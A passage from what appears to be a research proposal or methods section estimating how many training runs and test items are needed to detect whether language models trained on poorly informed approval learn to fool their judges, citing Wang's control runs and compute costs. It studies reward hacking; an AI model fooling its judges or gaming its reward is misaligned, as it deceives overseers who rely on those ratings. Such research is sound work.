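independent items. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The square brackets contain the variation expected from right and wrong answers. Ten rewordings of one bug don't count as ten independent items, so writing 1,560 would be a good deal of work. Giving every model the same items would reduce the number somewhat, because differences in difficulty would partly cancel out.

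This calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. Two runs with the same reward can also produce different models, because chance affects which replies the model tries and learns from in each run. In Wang's control runs with the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.8 points in one run and rose by 5.2 in the other. When the same model was trained with one of the judges, one run passed Wang's threshold for the judge being substantially fooled at step 119, while the other three never reached it.

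Suppose true accuracy varies between runs of the same arm with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run per arm, the gap between two arms would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points from chance differences in training alone, almost as large as the 5-point effect. Testing on a million questions would measure those two models very precisely, but wouldn't show whether another pair would differ in the same way. With 1,560 items per run, detecting the effect would take about eight runs per arm.

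Testing whether approval does more harm when raters see less is harder still, because it means comparing two differences. Detecting a 5-point gap between them would take about 14 runs for each of the four rewards. A much larger effect, like the one in the simulated shop, would take far fewer.

If every run in the arm used the same reward model, that model's quirks would affect all of them, and adding more runs would not make the result general. Researchers should train several reward models, each on ratings from a different group of people, and divide the runs among them. They would also need to repeat the experiment with another base model before drawing conclusions about language models in general.

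The four basic rewards, three interventions, random-error arm and irrelevant-sentence arm make nine conditions, so eight runs of each would be 72 runs. If each took as long as a run of the corrected reading experiment, which needed eight processors for about three days, the same hardware would be busy for about 216 days. Short programs and a small model should need much less computing time. A group with a limited budget could begin with the four basic rewards and add the interventions only if poorly informed approval does the damage they are meant to prevent.
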